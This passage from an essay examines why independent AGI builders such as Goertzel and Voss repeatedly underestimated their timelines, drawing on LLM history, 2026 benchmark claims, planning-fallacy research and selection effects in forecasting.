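The general-purpose systems that people use today came from large neural networks, not from either man's design. Engineers trained these networks on enormous amounts of data instead of assembling them from planned mental faculties.

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, supplied part of the method with an early program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. Its designers used the same network and settings for every game, but trained a fresh copy on each. This was close to what Voss had wanted from his security monitor and maze explorer. DeepMind published the scores, so other researchers could see where the program did well and failed.

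The larger advance came from training networks on language. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that calculates how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others. To train one, engineers feed it text and have it assign a probability to every word or fragment that might come next. Backpropagation then calculates how to change each of the network's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. Computers repeat this over trillions of fragments. A network has to learn a good deal about mathematics, cooking and people to predict proofs, recipes and arguments well.

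OpenAI made its networks much larger and found that they kept improving. ChatGPT brought such models to the public, and companies then trained them further on people's ratings and on problems whose answers a computer can check. They also gave the models tools for tasks such as browsing the web and running code.

The cost was far higher than anything the independent builders had proposed. The Next Web reported (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Together, these figures imply adjusted costs of almost $21 billion in three months, or about $2 million every 13 minutes. At that rate, all the money Webmind ever raised would have lasted a little over two hours.

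A company's spending is not the minimum cost of AGI, however, because OpenAI also spends money on running its models for customers, selling them, keeping up with rivals, and experiments that fail. The first team to solve a problem usually pays for mistakes that later teams can avoid. Voss objects that people learn language without ten trillion words or gigawatts of power, which is good reason to think cheaper methods are possible. But his and Goertzel's projects have not yet demonstrated one that reaches human level.

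### The promises under two definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. A week later, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

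Astra meets a weak definition of AGI, which requires one program that can learn and reason across many kinds of task about as well as people who are good at them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematical problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects.

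Voss's complaint about Deep Blue, that it could not even play checkers, does not apply to Astra. ARC-AGI-3 puts a program into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a strong definition, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult in all the main cognitive abilities. It scores systems from 0 to 100%, using a theory of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Its published profiles cover GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now old models. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions of intelligence that researchers have proposed. Astra also did much worse on some tests of practical work, scoring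 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show a more specific weakness. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the testers used OpenAI's own connection, which preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Astra evidently had the ability, but it relied heavily on outside software to maintain its train of thought, whereas people can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without such help.

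ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measured only a very specific part of intelligence and that there would probably never be a single test for all of it.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) described a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. But as the AGI Society pointed out, a more capable internal model found the proof. Astra formalised and checked it. A company's systems together may cover more of human ability than any one of them does. On the strong definition, nobody has yet shown that AGI exists.

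The accuracy of the forecasts about the whole field depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Voss predicted in December 2005 that someone would build AGI in less than ten years. If Astra was the first system to meet the weak definition, his forecast was almost 11 years too early, and Goertzel's forecast of 2020 was about six years too early. If an earlier model met it, both errors are a few years smaller. Legg's forecast was very good under the weak definition. Under the strong definition, AGI has not yet been built, so Voss's forecast and Goertzel's 2020 forecast were wrong, and Goertzel's 2029 forecast is still open.

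The choice does not affect the estimates for the builders' own designs. Webmind's engine was due in mid-2002 and Voss's AGI between 2008 and 2011, and neither had reached human level by December 2026. The conditional promises turned out as follows.

| Promise | Condition | What arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2001: a thinking machine in one to two years | $2 million | No investment of that kind; consulting paid for part-time work | No thinking machine |
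| Goertzel, 2006: a positive Singularity in ten years | Really trying | A vast effort from about 2022, mostly on other designs | No Singularity by 2016; due about 2032 if the clock started in 2022 |
| Goertzel, 2008: amazing results in as little as three years | $1.5 million a year, great care and some luck | $36 million in 2017, largely for decentralised infrastructure | A scalable framework by 2026, but no AGI |
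| Voss, 2014: an engine prototype in 30 months | $4 million, already secured | The money | An assistant, Aigo, by 2017 |
| Voss, about the start of 2026: adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months | About 50 more people | A team of 12 when he made the promise | Still open |

The record contains no case in which an investor gave one of these builders the full sum for AGI alone and the promised date then passed without it. Webmind came closest, with about $21 million, but it put some of its effort into products. A defender can therefore still say that nobody has properly tested the promises. However, Goertzel and Voss did have access to larger sums than some they had once called sufficient, and each time other work took a large share.

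### What the builders got right

The builders were right that general intelligence was a practical goal. Around 2000 they were nearly alone in organising companies around it, and by 2026 some of the largest companies in the world had done the same. They were also right that building one narrow program after another was a poor route, since the same LLM can now translate, write software and discuss medicine. Goertzel's near-term forecasts have also improved. In January 2026 he forecast AI contributions to long-unsolved mathematics, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof came that September.

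Goertzel also thinks events support hybrid designs. After trying GPT-5 Pro in 2025, he called it a remarkable technical achievement but said it was not AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*. He thinks an LLM can be a valuable component, something like a knowledge oracle, in a system with other methods at its centre. He told Shapira that the industry was already adding such methods. Theorem-proving systems pair an LLM with a proof checker, and coding agents run their code to see whether it works. He also saw a great deal of symbolic machinery in some 600,000 lines of the software behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which became public by accident.

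He is right that the best products are no longer bare LLMs. But the additions mostly give an LLM tools, memory and a way to check its work. That is far from Novamente's scheme, in which logic, evolution and an attention economy were to do the thinking together. A reader who commented on Goertzel's spring post argued that Claude Code already reasons in inspectable steps by writing its ideas as programs, running them and revising them. The reader thought that people do much the same on paper and have no reasoning engine in their heads.

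ARC Prize's testers saw something similar in Astra. Given an unfamiliar game, it wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. This supports the builders' old belief that a mind needs compact symbolic models of its world. It also suggests that a trained network can produce such models itself, without designers building a logic engine and working out how to control it.

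Some of Goertzel's other criticisms of LLMs soon became outdated. In the spring of 2026 he wrote that returns from larger training runs had flattened, and that the improvements were not the kinds of generalisation AGI researchers cared about. Astra's results on unfamiliar environments, which came out that September, show the kind of generalisation he said was missing. They do not refute his claim that scale alone is insufficient, because OpenAI may have changed its methods as well as its computing budget.

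His criticism of how the models learn is stronger. Engineers freeze an LLM's internal numbers after training, so once released it can keep new knowledge only in its current context or in outside notes. Simply training it further on new material tends to make it lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Voss makes the same point when he calls learning on the fly the most fundamental requirement of AGI.

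As a remedy, Goertzel proposes predictive coding, in which each part of a network keeps adjusting itself to reduce the errors in its own predictions. His team has written predictive coding software called FabricPC, which he hopes will let an LLM keep learning while OmegaClaw works. He acknowledges that academics have explored such methods for some time without scaling them up.

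## Why the estimates were too low

None of the independent builders' designs had reached human level by December 2026, although most of their estimated completion dates had long passed.

| Date | Builder | Estimated time | Money or staff | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Webmind, then called Intelligenesis | Version 1.0 in about eight months | None named | None | Version 0.5 in early 2001 |
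| April 2001 | Goertzel | One to two years | $2 million | Funding | Money never came; no thinking machine |
| April 2001 | Former Webmind employee | Three months | None | None | No known result |
| 2001 | Artificial Intelligence NV | Ten years | "Complete financial backing" | None | No known program that passed the Turing test |
| December 2005 | Voss | Three to six years | None named | None | A telephone service in 2008; no AGI |
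| Early 2007 | Goertzel | Five years | No figure | Enough funding, and everything going right | Full funding never came; no AGI |
| 2008 | Goertzel | Three to ten years | $1.5 million to $10 million a year | Adequate funding | $36 million in 2017, largely for other work; no AGI |
| About the start of 2026 | Voss | 18 to 24 months | About 50 more people | Getting the staff | Still open |

The first row concerns a product that the company did not describe as human-level.

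Goertzel called Webmind three quarters finished in 2001, but put his later work at about 40% complete in 2007 and again in 2010. The designs differed, so the lower figures do not mean that his team had gone backwards. Each figure was a share of the tasks he knew about at the time, so it left out any he had not yet discovered.

### Tasks missing from the list

Suppose that each task a team finishes reveals r new ones on average, and that the new tasks reveal others at the same rate. A team that starts with n known tasks will discover n × r more while finishing them, then n × r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the expected total is:

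n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r)

For a team that starts with 20 tasks, the total depends heavily on r:

| New tasks per finished task (r) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 400 |
| 1 or more | No finite total |

The job is a quarter bigger than planned at r = 0.2, which a prudent manager might allow for, but five times as big as planned at r = 0.8.

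A team in this position can also overstate its progress without being dishonest. At r = 0.8, a team that has finished 40 tasks will have discovered 32 on top of its original 20. It knows of 52 tasks and reports that it is 77% finished. But the 12 remaining tasks will lead to 48 more, for a total of 100, so the team has finished only 40% of the work. The resemblance to Goertzel's two figures is a coincidence.

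This is only an illustration, since nobody recorded Webmind's tasks in a way that would let anyone calculate r, and real tasks differ in size. Still, the company's history looks like that of a project with a high r, because work on one version kept revealing the need for something else, such as a rewritten core or learning by experience. In 2000 the team had some reason to think r was falling, because it had begun to remove types of agent instead of adding them. But running the complete system then revealed the problems of speed and tuning.

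After the closure, Goertzel wrote that the team could redo everything very fast with what it now knew. That was a reasonable belief if the team had spent most of the four years finding out what the tasks were. He then started again with a simpler design, but it also involved tasks he had not yet discovered.

AI researchers had met this problem before. In 1982 a Fortune article described a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple system that works is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the research funder Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the article's explanation that at the next step the number of possibilities usually exploded and the cost became prohibitive. Novamente's trouble with inference control was an example of this.

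### The planning fallacy

The builders' task lists were too short because some tasks were hidden, but that doesn't explain why the builders kept trusting the lists. By 2001, Webmind's staff had four years of evidence that new tasks would appear.

Psychologists have found the same behaviour in people with much smaller projects. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their final-year theses. Four had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they had predicted.

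The researchers had also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. The average answer was 48.6 days, a week less than the students actually took, and fewer than half of them finished by the date they had given.

The students in Buehler and colleagues' study took 64% longer than they had expected. The same overrun would turn Goertzel's 18 to 24 months into about 30 to 39 months, and Voss's three to six years into roughly five to ten, giving him until late 2015. Buehler and colleagues also mention the Sydney Opera House, which many people consider the worst planning disaster. In 1957 its planners expected to finish in early 1963, but it took 16 years instead of about six, and a reduced version opened in 1973. If Voss's upper estimate of six years had been wrong by as much, his company would have had AGI by about 2022. Ordinary planning error can therefore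 explain only part of why the estimates were too low.

The later experiments suggest why experience did not correct the estimates. In one, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about past projects, and 3% were about what might go wrong.

In another study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. One group simply predicted when they would finish, and 29% finished by the time they predicted. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar work in the past. This hardly helped, and 38% finished by their predicted time. A third group also used their past experience to imagine how they might finish this exercise as close to the deadline as usual. Of these students, 60% finished by their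 predicted time, and their average prediction of 7.0 days matched the average time they took. Their individual predictions were no closer than those of the other groups, but were as likely to be too long as too short.

In April 2001, Goertzel was in much the same position as the second group. He remembered the earlier delays and had the investors in his rocket dialogue cite them as an argument, but he did not lengthen his own estimate to account for them.

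People can also explain past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant. Buehler and colleagues asked students about a time they had finished late and a time a friend had. The students gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own lateness than for their friend's. A backer's last-minute withdrawal is a cause of this kind, but Goertzel also gave a lasting one, the inefficiency of creative research.

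Estimating as a team may have added to the optimism. The British Psychological Society describes a later study by Buehler and two colleagues in which people estimating in groups thought more about their own and their team-mates' ability. Goertzel wrote at length about how brilliant his staff were. The researchers suggested collecting team members' forecasts separately and then combining them.

Outside observers were too pessimistic instead. When 123 other students predicted when the people in the computer exercise would finish, their average answer was 8.5 days. The people doing the work had said 5.5, and the true figure was 6.8. The observers mentioned possible obstacles about four times as often. An investor who had doubled every engineer's estimate would have been too pessimistic about some good projects.

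### Similar to what?

The usual remedy is the outside view. The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises people who take it to ignore whatever seems special about their own project. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a more formal version, in which the planner collects a sample of similar projects, finds the distribution of their times or costs, and compares the new project with them.

Planners can estimate how long an opera house will take from how long other large public buildings took. It was much less clear which projects Webmind should be compared with. If it was a large software project, it would probably be finished, but late. If it was an attempt at general intelligence, the comparable projects were Cyc, Soar and Japan's Fifth Generation. None of these had produced a thinking machine by 2001, although Cyc had been running for 17 years, so planners had no completion times to average.

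Goertzel would have rejected the second comparison by saying that those projects had the wrong design. Any builder with a new idea can make this objection, and one of them may eventually be right. Buehler and colleagues noticed a mild form of this difficulty in everyday work, where past tasks can seem too different from the present one to compare.

Webmind's own earlier deadlines were one comparison that was hard to reject. In April 2001, version 1.0 was already 15 months late and, going by the version number, half finished. Anyone could have used that fact without having an opinion on whether the design was good.

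### Who starts a company

Builders can also be far too optimistic as a group even if the larger population they come from is not. Suppose 100 able people each estimate how long it will take to build AGI, and the right answer is 30 years. Half of the estimates are too high and half too low, and about two thirds are within a factor of three of the right answer, between 10 and 90 years. Now suppose only people who expect to finish in under five years start companies, because hardly anyone will invest in a longer project.

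The five-year cut-off is one sixth of 30 years. If the estimates follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number of years), the cut-off lies ln 6 / ln 3 = 1.63 standard deviations below the middle. About 5% of the estimates fall below it, so about five of the 100 people start companies. The typical founder expects to need three or four years. Every founder's estimate is too low by a factor of more than six, although the 100 people as a group had no bias.

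The result depends on how widely opinions scatter. With a factor of two instead of three, only about one person in 200 would start a company. But three is realistic. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. A log-normal curve fitted to those two figures has a median of about 40 years and a scatter of almost exactly three. Even one person's opinion could vary widely. According to Goertzel, a colleague at Webmind changed every few months from thinking AI was easy to thinking it was impossible.

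Yudkowsky had argued that the people still attempting AGI were mostly those who could not see how hard it was. The calculation works even if the founders were as able as the rest, because it only requires that their estimates happened to be low.

Some well-informed people gave longer estimates and did not found companies on short ones, including Legg and many of the specialists at the 2009 AGI conference. This would be expected if selection was at work.

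Selection explains the founders' later estimates less well. Someone whose estimate was too low by chance should raise it when the date passes. Goertzel raised his somewhat between 2001 and 2008, but Voss's latest estimate is shorter than the one he gave in 2005.

### Larger collections of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for similar biases in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which the Singularity Institute had collected. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

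Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the column recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, rather than whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups, and Goertzel was counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. AGI researchers placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

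The comparison with failed predictions was also flawed, because short-range predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year predictions from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an example of this kind to show that a resemblance between the failed predictions and the whole set is not evidence that people kept repeating the same error. It is better to compare earlier and later predictions directly, and those made before and after 2000 did place AI a similar number of years ahead.

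AI Impacts, a research group, also removed duplicates, survey results and entries about other subjects from the data and added some missing predictions, which left 65. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (MIRI is the Singularity Institute's later initials), the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, though these groups contained only 13 and 16 predictions.

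AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains the 18-year gap partly by self-selection, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts admitted that the AGI researchers might also have known more, which looks more likely in 2026 than it did then. If GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, both groups' median dates were too late. The independent builders' worst errors were therefore about their own projects, since people who shared their optimism about the field forecast fairly well.

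The estimates were also too low partly because people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public. Public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than those that similar people gave in surveys. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who are writing books about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it in their books, and the others may not. The effect persists in recent forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* checked forecasts made between 2023 and 2025 about what AI would do in 2025 and found that most had expected too much, but noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot.

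Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from any of this. He found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Many of the predictions were not independent, because the people who made them read and talked to each other.

The collections also consist mainly of forecasts of when AI will arrive, which differ from the builders' promises in how soon they can be tested. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years may get attention now and can't be embarrassed by the prediction for most of a career. Goertzel in 2001 and Voss in 2005 named dates only a few years away. That was braver, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they chose dates to avoid being proved wrong.

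### Asking for money

Founders nevertheless had a strong reason to name short dates. Goertzel recalled that in parts of 1998 and 1999 a company could raise substantial sums on "a strong personality and a well-articulated dream". Investors who wanted their money back in five years would not have funded a dream that would take 30. Muehlhauser quotes a similar admission from 1982 by the AI researcher Patrick Winston, who said that researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money for AI was scarce.

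Founders could give such low estimates without lying. A founder who privately thinks that a project will take between two and twenty years can sincerely say "two years, if everything goes right", and the listener remembers only the two years.

There is good evidence that the builders believed most of what they said. In early 1999 Webmind's founders tried to take less money than investors offered, which would make no sense if they were exaggerating to raise as much as possible. When the company closed, a handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working without pay, some living off savings or a spouse's income. Voss gave his estimate of three to six years at a meeting about law rather than in a pitch to investors. The Waterloo experiments also show that people can be this optimistic when they have nothing to sell. In one, the researchers told some students that the only purpose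 was to check their predictions, and those students were just as overoptimistic as the rest.

The need for money probably affected how the builders made their promises more than it affected what they believed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classes a plan as a kind of conditional prediction that it will succeed if someone carries it out. Such a condition is legitimate, as when a bridge builder promises to finish within two years of being paid.

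But nobody could check whether the condition of "really trying" had been met, and the meaning of success was even vaguer. Goertzel recalled an early investor who asked what it would even mean for the software to work, and then gave an answer that almost any result would satisfy: "I'm sure it will do something interesting."

Armstrong and colleagues also recommend looking for assumptions that a prediction leaves unstated. "Two years if we get the money" assumes that money is the only thing missing.

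### The wrong design

Perhaps no amount of work would have been enough. The explanations so far assume that the builders could have succeeded but underestimated the work required. If Webmind's design could not produce a mind, 18 months may have been a fair estimate for completing the program, but no amount of time would have made it intelligent.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is hard work and money, and insight. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, at least for other people's projects, but nobody is good at predicting insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture still unproved when they wrote. Mathematicians seldom guessed when someone would prove it, although they could state exactly what needed proving. The arrival of AGI was harder to predict because nobody could say which insights were missing, or whether any were.

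Their summary of research on expert judgment supports the same conclusion. Experts tend to do well when a task is repeated, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they quickly learn whether they were right. Building the first AGI had none of these features. A Webmind engineer could find out within minutes whether a piece of code ran, but had no similarly quick way to tell whether it brought the system closer to thinking.

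According to an article that Muehlhauser cites, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and would take between five and 500 years. The independent builders, Voss most explicitly, believed that the necessary conceptual breakthroughs had already been made.

Cost estimates varied just as widely. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to transform science would arrive in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Goertzel's estimate of $2 million was 1/250 of that, even before adjusting for inflation. There was no agreed list of what the work included, so neither man could have shown that the other had left something out.

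Forecasters do much better when the goal is well defined. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which Grace had asked AI experts when machines would reach particular milestones, such as writing a school history essay, which everybody can recognise. The experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six. The survey averaged many opinions and the experts had no company to fund, so clear goals may not be the only reason they did better.

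Neither Goertzel's designs nor Voss's have reached human level in more than 20 years, while other people have built general-purpose systems by a different method. This is the best evidence that the designs were wrong. It is strong evidence that they were not the quickest route to AGI, but weaker evidence that they could never work, because Goertzel has never run his full set of components together at a large scale.

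The history of neural networks is a reason for caution here. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks had serious limits, and funding for neural network research fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. A reasonable observer in the 1970s could have called neural networks a failed design. Expert standing was no guide either. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher from outside the field, was right in his criticisms, but Armstrong and colleagues judged that the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where leading researchers launched the field, should have seemed far more reliable.

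In 2001 Goertzel raised another possible reason when he said he feared becoming "the Charles Babbage of AI". Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century and spent his money and his life on it, but never finished because it was too complicated to build with the technology he had. Most of his contemporaries died thinking the design was nonsense. If Goertzel's case is like Babbage's, his design may be sound even though his estimates were wrong, because $2 million could not have bought the technology he lacked.

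### How to tell the explanations apart

A wrong design looks the same to its builders as a right design with many hidden tasks. In both cases, the team finishes a task, finds that the system does not yet think, and adds more tasks to the list. We therefore cannot tell from Webmind's history which kind of design it had, and more history of the same kind would not help.

The tests that Goertzel proposed in 2026, with and without each new mechanism, could show whether the design was flawed or only unfinished in 2001. If the scores keep rising as his team adds the planned parts, the design was probably unfinished. If the team adds nearly all of them and the scores stay flat, the design itself is more likely to be the problem. The team should write down beforehand how much improvement it expects, or it will be able to explain away either result.

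Dated task lists would give a rough value for r. If the number of new tasks for each finished one falls year after year, a project is getting closer to some goal, even if it is late. Some of Goertzel's work has been open to volunteers since 2008, so an outsider could try to reconstruct such a list from the public records.

Private estimates would show how much the need for money affected the public ones. If Webmind's engineers told each other the work would take five years while the company told the public one, the public figure was a sales pitch, but it was an honest mistake if they gave the same short dates in their own diaries. Comparing the engineers' separate estimates with the one they agreed on as a team would also show whether discussion made them more optimistic.

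Selection could be tested by comparing what founders believed before they had a company or a design to defend with what similar people who stayed in their jobs believed. It would be supported if only the future founders had short estimates. If everyone's estimates were equally short, the whole group had misjudged the problem, and selection would not explain the error.

Voss's upper estimate was six years, and by December 2026 he had been working for 21 years since he gave it, with some interruption. He has therefore overrun by a factor of at least three and a half, far more than the students did and more than the Sydney Opera House. The planning fallacy can explain why a builder ignores earlier delays, but an error this large also requires a long list of unknown tasks, a founder whose views are at the extreme end of opinion, or a design that does not work.

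### A bet at long odds

A project can be worth funding even if its estimate is far too low. Suppose $2 million buys a stake that would be worth $10 billion if the company built AGI. The investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is one in 5,000, so someone who thought Goertzel was almost certainly wrong could still have reasonably invested.

Goertzel made a broader version of this argument about the internet boom, which he compared to the sudden burst of new animal species more than 500 million years ago. Investors could not tell which companies would succeed, so they funded a great many, and a few turned into Amazon and Yahoo. On this view, the failure of a company like Webmind is an expected part of finding out which ones will succeed. Optimism may also help the people doing the work. Buehler and colleagues suggest that when finishing late does little harm, the motivation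 that optimism provides can outweigh that harm.

The argument holds only if the price is right. Hidden tasks delay a project and also force the founder to ask for more money. In 2008 Goertzel thought $100 million would be ample to find out whether his design was good enough. At that price the same stake needs a one in 100 chance to break even, and a sceptic might well refuse. The argument also applies equally to everyone else who promises AGI, including the man who planned to build it in his apartment in three months, so an investor still needs a reason to choose one of them.

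A bet on AGI does not need a date. The "cocktail party" pitch for Webmind did not include one, and it was more accurate than any of the company's schedules.
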